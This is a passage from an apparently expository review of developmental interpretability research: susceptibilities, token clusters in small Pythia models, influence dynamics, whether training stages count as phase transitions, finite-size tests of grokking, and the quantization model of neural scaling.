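Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they ablated the head, for the two heads and two datasets they compared in detail. They conclude that susceptibilities carry information that ablation doesn't. The two measures need not agree, because susceptibilities rely on small random changes to a head, while ablation removes it completely. But without a correlation, ablation can't serve as a simple check on individual susceptibilities.

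### Susceptibilities over training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the susceptibility vectors of 260,000 tokens through the training of the same model. Each vector has 16 entries, one per head. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions and keeps close neighbours together where possible. They coloured each point by one of eight patterns, such as word endings, numbers or spacing tokens (including spaces, tabs and line breaks).

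At the end of training, the points formed a long, thin body, which the researchers named the "rainbow serpent" and which had bands of different colours. Its length reflects the dominant first component. At step 900 the body was even thinner and its colours were mixed. Susceptibilities for the different patterns changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, but clear bands appeared only after step 9,000.

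The induction circuit's development appeared in the pictures as a thickening of the body. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, repeated patterns moved to one side and word endings to the other. The second component's share of the variation among repeated patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Most of the improvement in in-context learning happened in the same period, as one would expect if the circuit was forming then.

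The most notable new finding was a structure that Wang, Baker and colleagues call the "spacing fin". A group of spacing tokens had separated from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it to form the fin. The fin consists mainly of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and those further out tend to follow longer runs. This suggests that the model tracks how many spaces came before, which could help it predict the layout of code. No one has worked out the mechanism, and the fin doesn't seem to depend on a small set of heads.

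UMAP can distort large distances and create clusters that aren't in the data. Wang, Baker and colleagues therefore redrew the plots with a wide range of settings and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in all of them. The fin appeared at every setting, but not in a plot of the first three principal components. The information that separates it is in the later components, each of which accounts for at most about 0.3% of the variation. The link with the number of preceding spaces doesn't depend on the projection, because it also appeared in the average susceptibilities.

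All four training runs produced a similar body with a fin. The fin developed less consistently, since the spacing tokens broke away from the body in two runs but not the other two. The heads' roles varied too. The induction heads were 1:6 and 1:7 in the main run, 1:0 in the second, 1:6 in the third, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. Two runs had only one induction head, so induction can't always divide into one head for code and another for natural language.

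The colours influenced which features the researchers noticed, but not where UMAP placed the points. The fin was probably more prominent because this model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often gave each space its own token.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for finer patterns in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. This time they found the clusters with a separate algorithm and used UMAP only for illustration.

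They first removed the response that all heads share, which would otherwise have dominated the distances between tokens. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the original high-dimensional space and searched for sets with low conductance:

conductance = links leaving the set / all links of tokens in the set

In this simplified form, a set with 100 links, 10 of which lead outside, has a conductance of 0.1. A low value means the tokens in the set are close to one another and well separated from the rest.

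The search found 510 clusters that the researchers could interpret. One contained exponents in mathematical formulas, another the endings of contractions such as "I'm" and "I've", and another words that introduce a conclusion, such as "thus" and "therefore". Some clusters grouped different tokens with a similar function. The same token could also fall into different clusters depending on its use, such as a slash in a division, a date or a file path.

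To explain the clusters, Gordon and colleagues break the data distribution down into *modes*, which are patterns that link types of context to likely next tokens. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables. The table here would list the probability of every next token after every context. Each token in context then has a set of scores for how strongly each mode accounts for it, and its susceptibility vector is

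χ(token) = Σ (score for mode × model's response to mode) − constant

Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar scores, so their vectors are close together. If the model has not learned a mode, its response to that mode is close to zero, so the mode can't separate tokens. On this account, clusters should appear during training as the model learns the corresponding patterns. The study examined a fully trained model, so it did not test that prediction, but the growing responses in the two-layer model are consistent with it. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown.

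The algorithm found the clusters without any labels, so they depend less on the researchers' categories than the coloured bands do. But the researchers described each cluster afterwards, and the algorithm requires choices such as how to define nearest neighbours.

Half of the clusters had a matching feature in sparse dictionaries that other researchers had trained on the larger Pythia-70M. Sparse dictionaries are a different tool for finding patterns inside a network. Gordon and colleagues also report that their clusters remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These models were trained separately, so the clusters are not just accidents of one small network, but they could still reflect the training data and tokenizer that the models share.

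Larger models are also expensive to study. According to Baker and colleagues, measuring every attention head at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

### Networks that learn from physical data

Researchers usually have to define the relevant patterns in text themselves, whereas physical systems often have meaningful quantities that they can change directly. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used two simulated systems to test whether susceptibilities can guide the choice of training data and detect a new ability.

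The first was percolation, in which each square on a 16-by-16 grid is filled with probability h. The researchers kept only grids with a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top, and trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict the squares one at a time. In the training data, h ranged from 0.35 to 0.6.

The ordinary susceptibility mostly showed how well the model was adjusting to this range. To isolate what it was learning about paths, Hitchcock and colleagues restricted the per-square losses to critical squares, which must be filled for a path to exist, given the squares the model has already seen. This version was positive throughout the range and highest at low values of h. They concluded that the model would learn to form paths more easily from sparser grids.

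They tested this by training new models on data weighted towards low or high values of h. As predicted, the models trained on more sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner. Simpler measures, including the loss and the size of its gradient, did not indicate this result as clearly. The result is stronger evidence than a match with a known circuit, because the measurement led to a prediction about a new experiment.

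The second system consisted of particles falling and colliding in a box. Here there was no natural quantity like h, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one from the total force of all collisions in a state, ψ. They gave each state x a new probability

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) exp(hψ(x))

Increasing h makes states with strong collisions more common. The transformer had to predict the particles' positions a short time later, and it needed its attention heads to pass information between particles.

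Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads was positive, so more collisions would have raised the expected loss. Later it quickly became negative as the model's errors on colliding particles dropped. When the researchers let all the weights vary instead of only those in the attention heads, the susceptibility stayed flat.

The result therefore depended on choosing the right part of the network and the right physical quantity. Hitchcock and colleagues knew that collisions were the main difficulty and that attention heads were likely to handle them. For an unexpected ability, researchers would have less to guide these choices, although they could calculate many quantities from the same draws with little extra computation. The study did not systematically test whether the results hold under different sampler settings.

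### How one training example affects another

The same mathematics can measure how individual training examples affect one another. An influence function estimates how the loss on one example would change if another had slightly more weight in training. In the Bayesian version, the influence of example i on example j is

−Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples under the local posterior. This is a susceptibility in which the loss on j takes the place of φ_C. A negative value means that giving i more weight would reduce the loss on j.

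Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another changes as the network develops. According to their theory, influence can peak sharply or change sign at the transitions between stages. Researchers often calculate influence for a single trained model, which treats it as fixed.

A simple case shows how a change of sign can happen. Suppose a network has to output 3 for birds and 1 for fish, and starts with 0 for both. An extra bird example pushes both outputs up, which also improves the output for fish. Later, the network has learned what the two groups have in common and outputs 2 for both. Another bird example still pushes the outputs up. If the shared part of the network responds more strongly than the part that distinguishes birds from fish, the output for fish moves further above 1, so the example now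 makes the network worse at fish.

Lee and colleagues derived this type of behaviour mathematically for a small model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and confirmed it in experiments. The shifts in influence matched the order in which the model learned the levels of the hierarchy. In language models, they found sudden changes in influence for tokens with a structural role, such as brackets and repeated patterns, and these changes coincided with known transitions.

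Influence values don't depend on a two-dimensional projection, but the comparison with stages depends on where researchers had already placed the boundaries, and the results for groups of tokens depend on how they define the groups. A change of sign isn't enough to identify a Bayesian phase transition. In the example with birds and fish, it only requires the network to learn what birds and fish share before it learns how they differ.

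## Whether these changes are phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a large system at equilibrium. When water passes 100 °C at normal pressure, the state with the lowest free energy changes from liquid to vapour, and the density drops abruptly. In a finite system every measurable quantity changes smoothly, though often over a very narrow range, and the change becomes perfectly sharp only if the system is infinitely large.

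A training run is a single path taken by one set of parameters, and it is usually far from equilibrium. In their agenda, Hoogland and colleagues compared a run to an individual particle and conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle.

The posterior fits the physical definition better. A physical system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), while the posterior gives each setting a weight proportional to exp(−nL) times the prior. The loss therefore corresponds to the energy, and adding samples is like cooling the system. In the earlier example with solutions A and B, the lowest free energy rises by about 0.100 per sample just before the crossing and by about 0.091 just after it. Physicists call a transition first-order when the slope jumps like this. In a second-order transition, the slope changes continuously,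 and some quantities grow without limit near the critical point.

This difference weakens two arguments in the 2023 agenda. Hoogland and his co-authors expected transitions to be easy to find because some quantities diverge, and they hoped for universality because very different physical systems can behave alike near a critical point. Both arguments rely on properties of second-order transitions. The crossings in the free energy formula are first-order, and first-order transitions generally have neither property. Transitions in training might still be easy to find and universal, but for other reasons.

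How sudden a crossing is depends mainly on the difference in LLC. A larger difference makes the crossing sharper, as a larger system size does in physics. In the example with A and B, where the LLCs differ by 15, going from odds of ten to one against B to ten to one in its favour takes about 4% more samples. For the pentagon and hexagon in the toy model of superposition, where the LLCs differ by 1.5, the same change in odds takes about 54% more.

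### The objection and the reply

When Hoogland announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur when networks larger than toy models are trained. The commenter knew of many S-shaped loss curves, in which the loss stays on a plateau, drops quickly and levels off again, but these did not show that the minima of any energy had changed. The commenter thought induction heads probably produce such a curve because several parts have to work together before any of them is useful.

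A co-author of the toy-model study by Chen and colleagues replied that there are two kinds of transition, Bayesian and dynamical. Only the Bayesian kind is a phase transition in the sense of statistical physics. The dynamical kind belongs to dynamical systems theory, and deep learning researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of it. It is easiest to recognise when there are two clear plateaus, which larger networks may not have.

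To connect the two, the co-author proposed the test described earlier, checking whether the LLC rises when the loss drops. The co-author accepted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

The commenter agreed that dynamical transitions are easy to establish by observation and asked researchers to say whether "phase transition" means an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

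A lower loss and a higher LLC imply that the two free energies cross somewhere, but not that the crossing caused the change in training. Any process that learns simple solutions before complex ones would produce the same pattern.

### A sudden drop without a threshold

A network with only two parameters shows what the commenter had in mind. Suppose that the product of a and b should equal 1, with the loss

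L = (1 − ab)²/2

With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

where t is training time. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

Starting from u = 0.001, the run goes as follows:

| Time | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
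| 4 | 0.749 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so both learn slowly while both are small. From the start, u doubles about every 0.35 time units, but the loss changes little until u is large enough to affect it noticeably. The product reaches one half after ½ log 999, or about 3.45, time units. Most of the drop in the loss happens between times 2 and 4, although the equations stay the same throughout.

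More components make the plateau longer. A single parameter that has to reach 1 goes from 0.001 to one half in about 0.7 time units, with no plateau. If the product of three equal parameters has to reach 1, the product takes about 9.1 time units to cover the same range. An attention head has a similar structure, because its query, key, value and output weights all have to be roughly right before the head can help.

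The example is still a dynamical transition, because the definition doesn't require a threshold. The gradient is zero at a = b = 0, and this critical point is a saddle point because the loss falls when a and b grow together and rises when they move in opposite directions. The run starts close to the saddle point and ends near the curve ab = 1, where the loss is at its minimum, so it passes from the influence of one critical point to that of another.

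It is less clear whether there is also a Bayesian transition. The two participants thought one would probably be easy to prove in toy cases like this. If each parameter has a normal prior centred on zero with variance 0.01, then ab at the peak of the posterior is zero up to n = 100 samples and 1 − 100/n after that, which is 0.5 at 200 samples and 0.9 at 1,000. If researchers draw a boundary between the region near zero and the region near the curve, they will find a sample size at which the second region starts to outweigh the first. This meets the definition that Chen and colleagues used, but the peak moves gradually rather than jumping.

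### Explanations that don't need a posterior

Deep linear networks extend the two-parameter example to a series of stages. If their inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and their weights start small and suitably aligned, the equations for a two-layer network split into independent copies of the example, one for each pattern in the data. A pattern of strength s follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

If all patterns start at u = 0.001, those of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.25 reach half their final values at about 3.5, 6.2 and 11.0 time units. The loss falls in three steps, one for each pattern, and a pattern's strength determines when its step occurs.

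The estimated LLC rises at each step in deep linear networks. This fits the Bayesian account, but each step also adds an independent direction to the network's output, so the solutions become more complex whatever drives the change. The timing of the steps could help to separate the accounts, because it depends on where training starts and the posterior doesn't. If u starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the first step comes about 1.15 time units later. This delay would not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which doesn't cover timing.

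Saddle points can also organise learning in nonlinear networks. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, studied small classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 128 units. They added a penalty on large weights to the error E, so that training minimised

E(w) + β‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. They increased β in small steps and trained the network until it converged at each value. The error rose in sudden jumps, of which they examined the five most pronounced. At each one, the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different trained weights jumped at the same values of β and at the same distances from zero in parameter space.

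The network jumps from one minimum to another, and β determines which of the two is better. Suppose that one minimum has an error of 0.5 and a sum of squared weights of 100, and another has an error of 0.3 and a sum of 300. The second is better when β is below 0.001, and the first is better when β is above it. Ersoy and colleagues showed that the penalty can create such a pair of minima, with a saddle point between them, where the error surface curves downwards. The network usually jumps at a higher β than the one at which the minima are equal, because it can stay for a while in a minimum that is no longer the best.

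This is close to the trade-off in SLT, but the size of the weights replaces the LLC, and the calculation doesn't involve a posterior over parameters. It also concerns a series of fully trained networks. Ersoy and colleagues leave open how the path they followed relates to that of an ordinary training run.

A third explanation is that the plateaus come from the statistics of the data. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and three rounds of rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones. There are eight symbols at each level, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. The transformers have to predict the last token of each sentence from the others.

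The heights of the first two plateaus follow from counting:

1. If the last three tokens form a triple, the first two of them leave an average of 8 × ¼ = 2 possible endings. A model that knows this has a loss of about log 2, or 0.69.
2. The last two tokens may instead form a pair, which also leaves about two possible endings. A model that looks only at the last few tokens can't tell which case it faces. This adds about ¾ log 2 to the loss, for a total of 1.21.

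To find the later plateaus, Parley calculated the best possible predictions for a model that knows only some levels of the grammar. The transformer's loss first settled near the higher of the two calculated values, then reached the lower one as the network learned to recognise, from earlier tokens, when the last three form a triple. For comparison, guessing evenly among the eight tokens gives a loss of about 2.08.

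Parley also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's internal activity at four checkpoints. The symbol each stage requires became readable at about that stage. This supports the explanation, although a symbol can be readable even if the network doesn't use it.

Neither the calculation nor the experiment uses an LLC. Parley does not establish how much data each stage needs, so its explanation accounts for the heights of the plateaus but not their lengths. SLT instead takes the loss of each solution as given and compares the solutions at different sample sizes. Both explanations could be right if each state of partial knowledge of the grammar corresponds to a region of parameters with its own LLC.

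### When loss and complexity both fall

Some stages are a more direct problem for the Bayesian reading, because both the loss and the LLC fall. Suppose that A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 20, while B has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 15. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n + 5 log n

This is positive at every sample size above 1, so there is no crossing that could explain why A came first.

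The induction circuit, the commenter's own example, formed over two of the five stages that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found in the two-layer language model. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage, while the estimated LLC fell. The rest of the circuit formed in the fourth, while the LLC rose. Of these two stages, the simple form of the theory explains at most the fourth.

Grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general rule, is another example. *Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking* reports a small experiment in which networks learned addition and multiplication together, and the LLC fell as they grokked. When one type of problem was more common, the networks grokked that type sooner and the LLC began to fall earlier. But the LLC curve had no separate stages for the two operations, although the experimenters had expected them.

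Researchers who favour SLT could answer that the smaller terms of the free energy formula could still produce a crossing, as Carroll and colleagues pointed out for grokking. For A and B to cross at 1,000 samples, these terms would have to add about 44.5 to the free energy of B relative to A. That corresponds to making B's region smaller by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Halving the region's width in 64 independent directions would be enough, and a language model has millions of parameters. For a crossing at a million samples, though, the width would have to be halved in about 14,500 directions.

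The smaller terms therefore can't be ruled out, but they also make the explanation hard to test. LLC estimates don't measure these terms, so a researcher who sees the LLC fall can always assume they were large enough to explain the fall. The explanation would be stronger if someone estimated the terms separately and found that they predicted in which stages the LLC falls.

It is also possible that the posterior gives the later solution more probability throughout, and SGD takes a long time to find it. The stage would then be a slow approach to equilibrium.

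### The missing link between Bayesian inference and SGD

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need a theory of how long a learning procedure takes to reach the solutions that the posterior favours. Such a theory would help supply the link between Bayesian inference and SGD that Vanessa Kosoy found missing when she reviewed the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues. SLT describes which solutions an ideal learner would favour after n samples, but a real learner might not have reached them.

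Kosoy suggested replacing ideal inference as the object of study with procedures such as a Markov chain sampler, which approaches the posterior if it runs for long enough. She wondered whether some geometric quantity determines how long the sampler needs (its relaxation time), as the learning coefficient determines how many samples are needed.

If a sampler has to cross a barrier where the loss is 0.01 higher than at its current solution, the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to exp(0.01n), where n is the number of training samples. With 1,000 samples this factor is about 22,000, and with 2,000 it is about 485 million. More data can therefore make a new solution harder to reach even as the posterior favours it more strongly. SGD has a different kind of noise, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but the same conflict arises whenever there is a barrier.

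The other missing piece in Kosoy's review is an explanation of what is special about transformers and other successful networks. SLT covers singular models in general, most of which are not useful for modelling language or images. She thought that with both pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning. Without the first, a Bayesian crossing is only a possible explanation for a change in training, even if researchers have estimated both LLCs correctly.

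### A finite-size test of grokking

Physicists have a standard test for whether a steep curve reflects a real phase transition: they measure the same quantity in systems of increasing size. At a transition, the curves get steeper with size and cross near a common point. The peak fluctuations also keep growing, whereas in a smooth crossover they level off.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p, so with p = 97, 60 + 80 gives 43. It trains on a fraction f of the p² possible pairs of numbers. The network only memorises answers when f is small, but can learn the rule when f is larger.

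They used p as the size of the system and f in the role of temperature. They measured order inside the network with

m = log(variance in the five main directions / variance in all other directions)

calculated from its internal activity on sums it had not seen. If the five directions contain half of the variance, m is 0, and if they contain 90%, m is about 2.2. The value rises when the network switches from scattered memorised answers to a compact representation.

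The first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination. A second one used six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions. The architecture and training settings stayed the same. To look for a common crossing, Bi and colleagues calculated a quantity known as the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over the random starts. The curves of U for different primes crossed near f = 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together. The variation in m between random starts also fitted a peak that grows as a power of p better than one that levels off. The two formulas had the same number of parameters, and their scores on a standard measure for comparing fits differed by a large amount in both experiments (11.4 in the first and 16.8 in the second).

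This is a stricter test than looking at one steep curve, because the curves could have failed to cross or the fluctuations could have levelled off. But the primes span less than a factor of eight, and Bi and colleagues compared the growing peak with only one formula for a smooth crossover. They also kept the network's width at 128, so the network's capacity could become the limit at larger primes. No run lasted more than 40,000 steps, so a network that would have grokked later counted as one that hadn't, which could affect where the boundary lies.

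The results don't show whether the transition is first-order or second-order. The Binder cumulant became negative at the two largest primes, as one might expect at a first-order transition. But the values of m formed a single group, whereas a first-order transition should produce two, one for each phase.

The main limitation for developmental interpretability is that Bi and colleagues varied the fraction of data and measured m at the end of training, averaging over the last 40 recorded checkpoints. Their result therefore concerns the state that networks reach with different amounts of data. This is closer to a Bayesian transition, which also depends on the amount of data, than to a sudden change during one run. They also did not estimate LLCs, so the experiment doesn't test the trade-off in SLT.

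### Word statistics in a small language model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition over training time. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and repeated the run with five random starts. At each checkpoint they generated text, divided it into words and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

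Several measures changed at about the same time, between roughly epochs 200 and 400 of 600 (an epoch is one pass through the data). The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. The loss curves stayed smooth, so this looks like a stage that isn't visible in the loss.

Hong and Hong's main evidence is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. The index is close to 1 when events are rare and independent. They calculated it separately for the numbers of correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words. For correct words it started near 1 and ended below it, and for incorrect words it did the reverse. They interpret this as a switch from random to regular use of correct words, and place the transition at epochs 230 to 250.

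Much of the switch that Hong and Hong describe would occur without any new regularity, simply because more of the words are correct. Suppose that each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the index is 1 − q. For incorrect words it is q. When q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones.

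The way Hong and Hong generated text may also have made the change look more sudden. By default, they chose the most likely character at each step. If the probability of the right character rises gradually from 49% to 51% while that of its only rival falls from 51% to 49%, the output switches from the wrong character to the right one, although the model has hardly changed. Hong and Hong knew that a measure with a cut-off can make smooth progress look like a jump, so they used continuous statistics. But they calculated those statistics from text that the model produced through a series of all-or-nothing choices.

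They could check this by measuring the probability the model gives to whole words in the original text, which doesn't require generating text. A finite-size test would also require repeating the experiment with several model or dataset sizes, and they used only one. Their results show that what the model writes can change quickly while its loss falls smoothly, but don't distinguish a phase transition from the gradual growth of probabilities that the loss already measures.

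## Whether transitions are too many or too few to be useful

Even with an agreed definition, phase transitions would only help researchers understand a network if there were few enough to study and they explained most of what the network ends up doing. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which this could fail:

| Problem | What happens in training | What researchers would see |
|---|---|---|
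| Too infrequent | A few large structures, such as induction heads, form in transitions, but almost everything else develops gradually | Features and skills keep changing steadily between transitions |
| Too frequent | Some of the weights are almost always in transition, and nobody can tell which transitions matter | Finer measurements keep revealing more transitions |
| Too large | Many transitions involve most of the network and can't be broken down | Most layers and heads change at once |
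| Too isolated | Important structures form in transitions but don't fit together into an account of the whole network | Removing an early structure has no effect on later ones |

The first two problems can occur together. A network might have a few large transitions that explain little of what it does, and thousands of small ones that nobody can sort.

### Size and isolation

Hoogland and colleagues took three findings as the main signs that learning is local. A 2021 study by Li and colleagues found that networks can perform very well even when training can move their parameters only within a space of very few dimensions. In 2018, Gur-Ari and colleagues showed that a classifier with k categories learns mostly within a k-dimensional space that changes slowly. Researchers can also remove many of a network's weights, which is called pruning, without much loss of performance.

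A change along a single direction in parameter space can affect the whole network. For example, adding 0.001 to every weight moves the parameters in one direction but alters every head and layer. Interpretability researchers need changes that involve few components, and the evidence on whether transitions are like this is mixed. The induction circuit consists of a few heads, but the "spacing fin" in the two-layer language model doesn't seem to depend on a small set of heads.

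There is less evidence about isolation. In the same two-layer model, some first-layer heads switched from simple multigrams to supporting second-layer heads, so at least some structures build on earlier ones. The order in which larger models acquire skills is also relevant.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If a network learns thousands of skills, each in a sudden step, its loss curve can still be smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how. They call an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, and make three assumptions:

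1. The network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. It learns the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which quanta are needed follows a power law.

The third assumption means that the k-th quantum is needed for a fraction

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of all samples. Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each sample depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those samples from b to a. After n quanta, the average loss is

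Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The part of the loss that the network can still remove therefore shrinks as a power of n. Researchers find similar power laws when they plot language models' loss against model size or the amount of training data.

With α = 1, the steps quickly become very small:

| Quanta learned | Share of the removable loss still left | Share of what is left that the next quantum removes |
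|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

After a model has learned a large number n of quanta, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for how the loss of the Pythia language models falls with their number of parameters. If α has that value, the next quantum after the first hundred removes only about 0.08% of the remaining loss.

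Many steps can also overlap in time, which is what Hoogland and colleagues meant by transitions that are too frequent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to its frequency. With α = 1, the hundredth quantum then takes 10,000 times as long as the first. If the first takes 10 steps, the network learns the hundredth at step 100,000 and another 41 by step 200,000. Suppose that the loss on each quantum's samples drops during the last tenth of the time it takes to learn. About five such drops would then be under way around step 100,000, and about 50 once the network had learned a thousand quanta.

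The timing rule is one of the model's less secure parts. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, implies that new skills are learned at a constant rate per training step, whereas under the original rule they arrive more and more slowly.

### Evidence for hidden jumps

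Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets their assumptions. A network receives 100 random bits and must classify the number of ones among three particular bits as odd or even. The task has 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and extra input bits indicate which version applies. The versions' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so some are much more common than others. During training, the loss on each version stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order from the most common version to the least common, and the average loss fell smoothly.

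The pattern was less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most, it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, as human height depends on many genes.

That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. A sudden drop counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement as many, so almost any curve fits. Researchers would need to identify the quanta independently of the curve. Michaud and colleagues tried this by grouping tokens on which the model's gradients were similar, and tentatively found that the sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law. But *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such groups often don't correspond to skills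 people can recognise.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to networks trained repeatedly on the same text. Repetition doesn't supply new rare skills, so the number of quanta a network can learn depends on the amount of distinct text as well as the network's size.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), by Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, gives more direct evidence of hidden jumps. Their method, POLCA, splits the changes in each token's loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space, then groups tokens whose contributions change in similar ways. Some groups matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The ordinary loss on these tokens fell smoothly, but the contribution from a single direction changed suddenly. When the researchers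 grouped tokens by their ordinary loss, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

One contribution to the loss can change suddenly without a sudden change in what the network can do. Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, with all of the improvement coming from movement in one direction until step 5,000 and from movement in another direction after that. The total loss follows a straight line, but each contribution has a corner at step 5,000. A different choice of directions could remove the corner. The number of breakthroughs therefore depends partly on how researchers divide up the loss.

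### Can researchers ignore the small transitions?

Murfet did not expect small transitions to overwhelm researchers, because small transitions are hard to detect. He thought that transitions probably come in a range of sizes, from the formation of induction heads at the large end to changes in how a network packs individual features into its dimensions at the small end. He expected researchers to find the large transitions first and smaller ones as their tools improved, much as physicists need more energy and better instruments to study matter at smaller scales.

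This answers a practical worry about too many detections, but a transition can matter even if it is hard to see. In the quantization model, a quantum's effect on the loss depends on how often it is needed. With α = 1, the 101st quantum is needed for one sample in about 16,800, and the 1,000th for one in about 1.6 million. A test set of 10,000 samples would probably contain no examples of either. If the 1,000th quantum were the ability to exploit a certain kind of security flaw, its rarity in the training text would not be a measure of its importance.

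Measures that focus on one kind of data, such as susceptibilities, could make a rare skill easier to detect, but researchers would have to know which data to look at. Murfet himself described how the approach could turn out to be useless for alignment. There might be a few large transitions that anyone can see without new tools, while the ones that matter are all much smaller, too small to study with reasonable resources.

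### How the count depends on the measurement

The number of transitions that researchers find also depends on how often they save checkpoints and how much they smooth their measurements. If they save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a change that takes 50 steps and one that takes 900 can look the same. Smoothing a measurement by averaging it over 1,000 steps turns an instant jump into a slope 1,000 steps long, and can merge two jumps 500 steps apart into one. But without smoothing, random variation produces peaks and troughs that look like boundaries between stages.

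The choice of time axis can also make gradual learning look like a transition. Suppose that a network closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in some skill at every step, so that after t steps its progress is 1 − exp(−t/1,000). It improves fastest at the start, with no initial plateau, and then slows down. Its progress is about 1% at step 10, 10% at step 100, 63% at step 1,000 and almost 100% at step 10,000. On a logarithmic time axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, this curve has a plateau, a steep rise and another plateau. Logarithmic axes are useful because so much happens early in training, but a curve with this shape isn't enough to show a transition.

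The choice of metric has been more controversial. "Emergent abilities" seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from metrics that score gradual progress as either success or failure, as Hong and Hong recount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, a score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size. If researchers record only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score rises gradually.

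Requiring a long answer to be completely correct has a similar effect. If a model gets each of ten tokens right independently with the same probability, its chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the tenth power:

| Probability of each token | Probability of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mostly found smooth curves when they used continuous metrics, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

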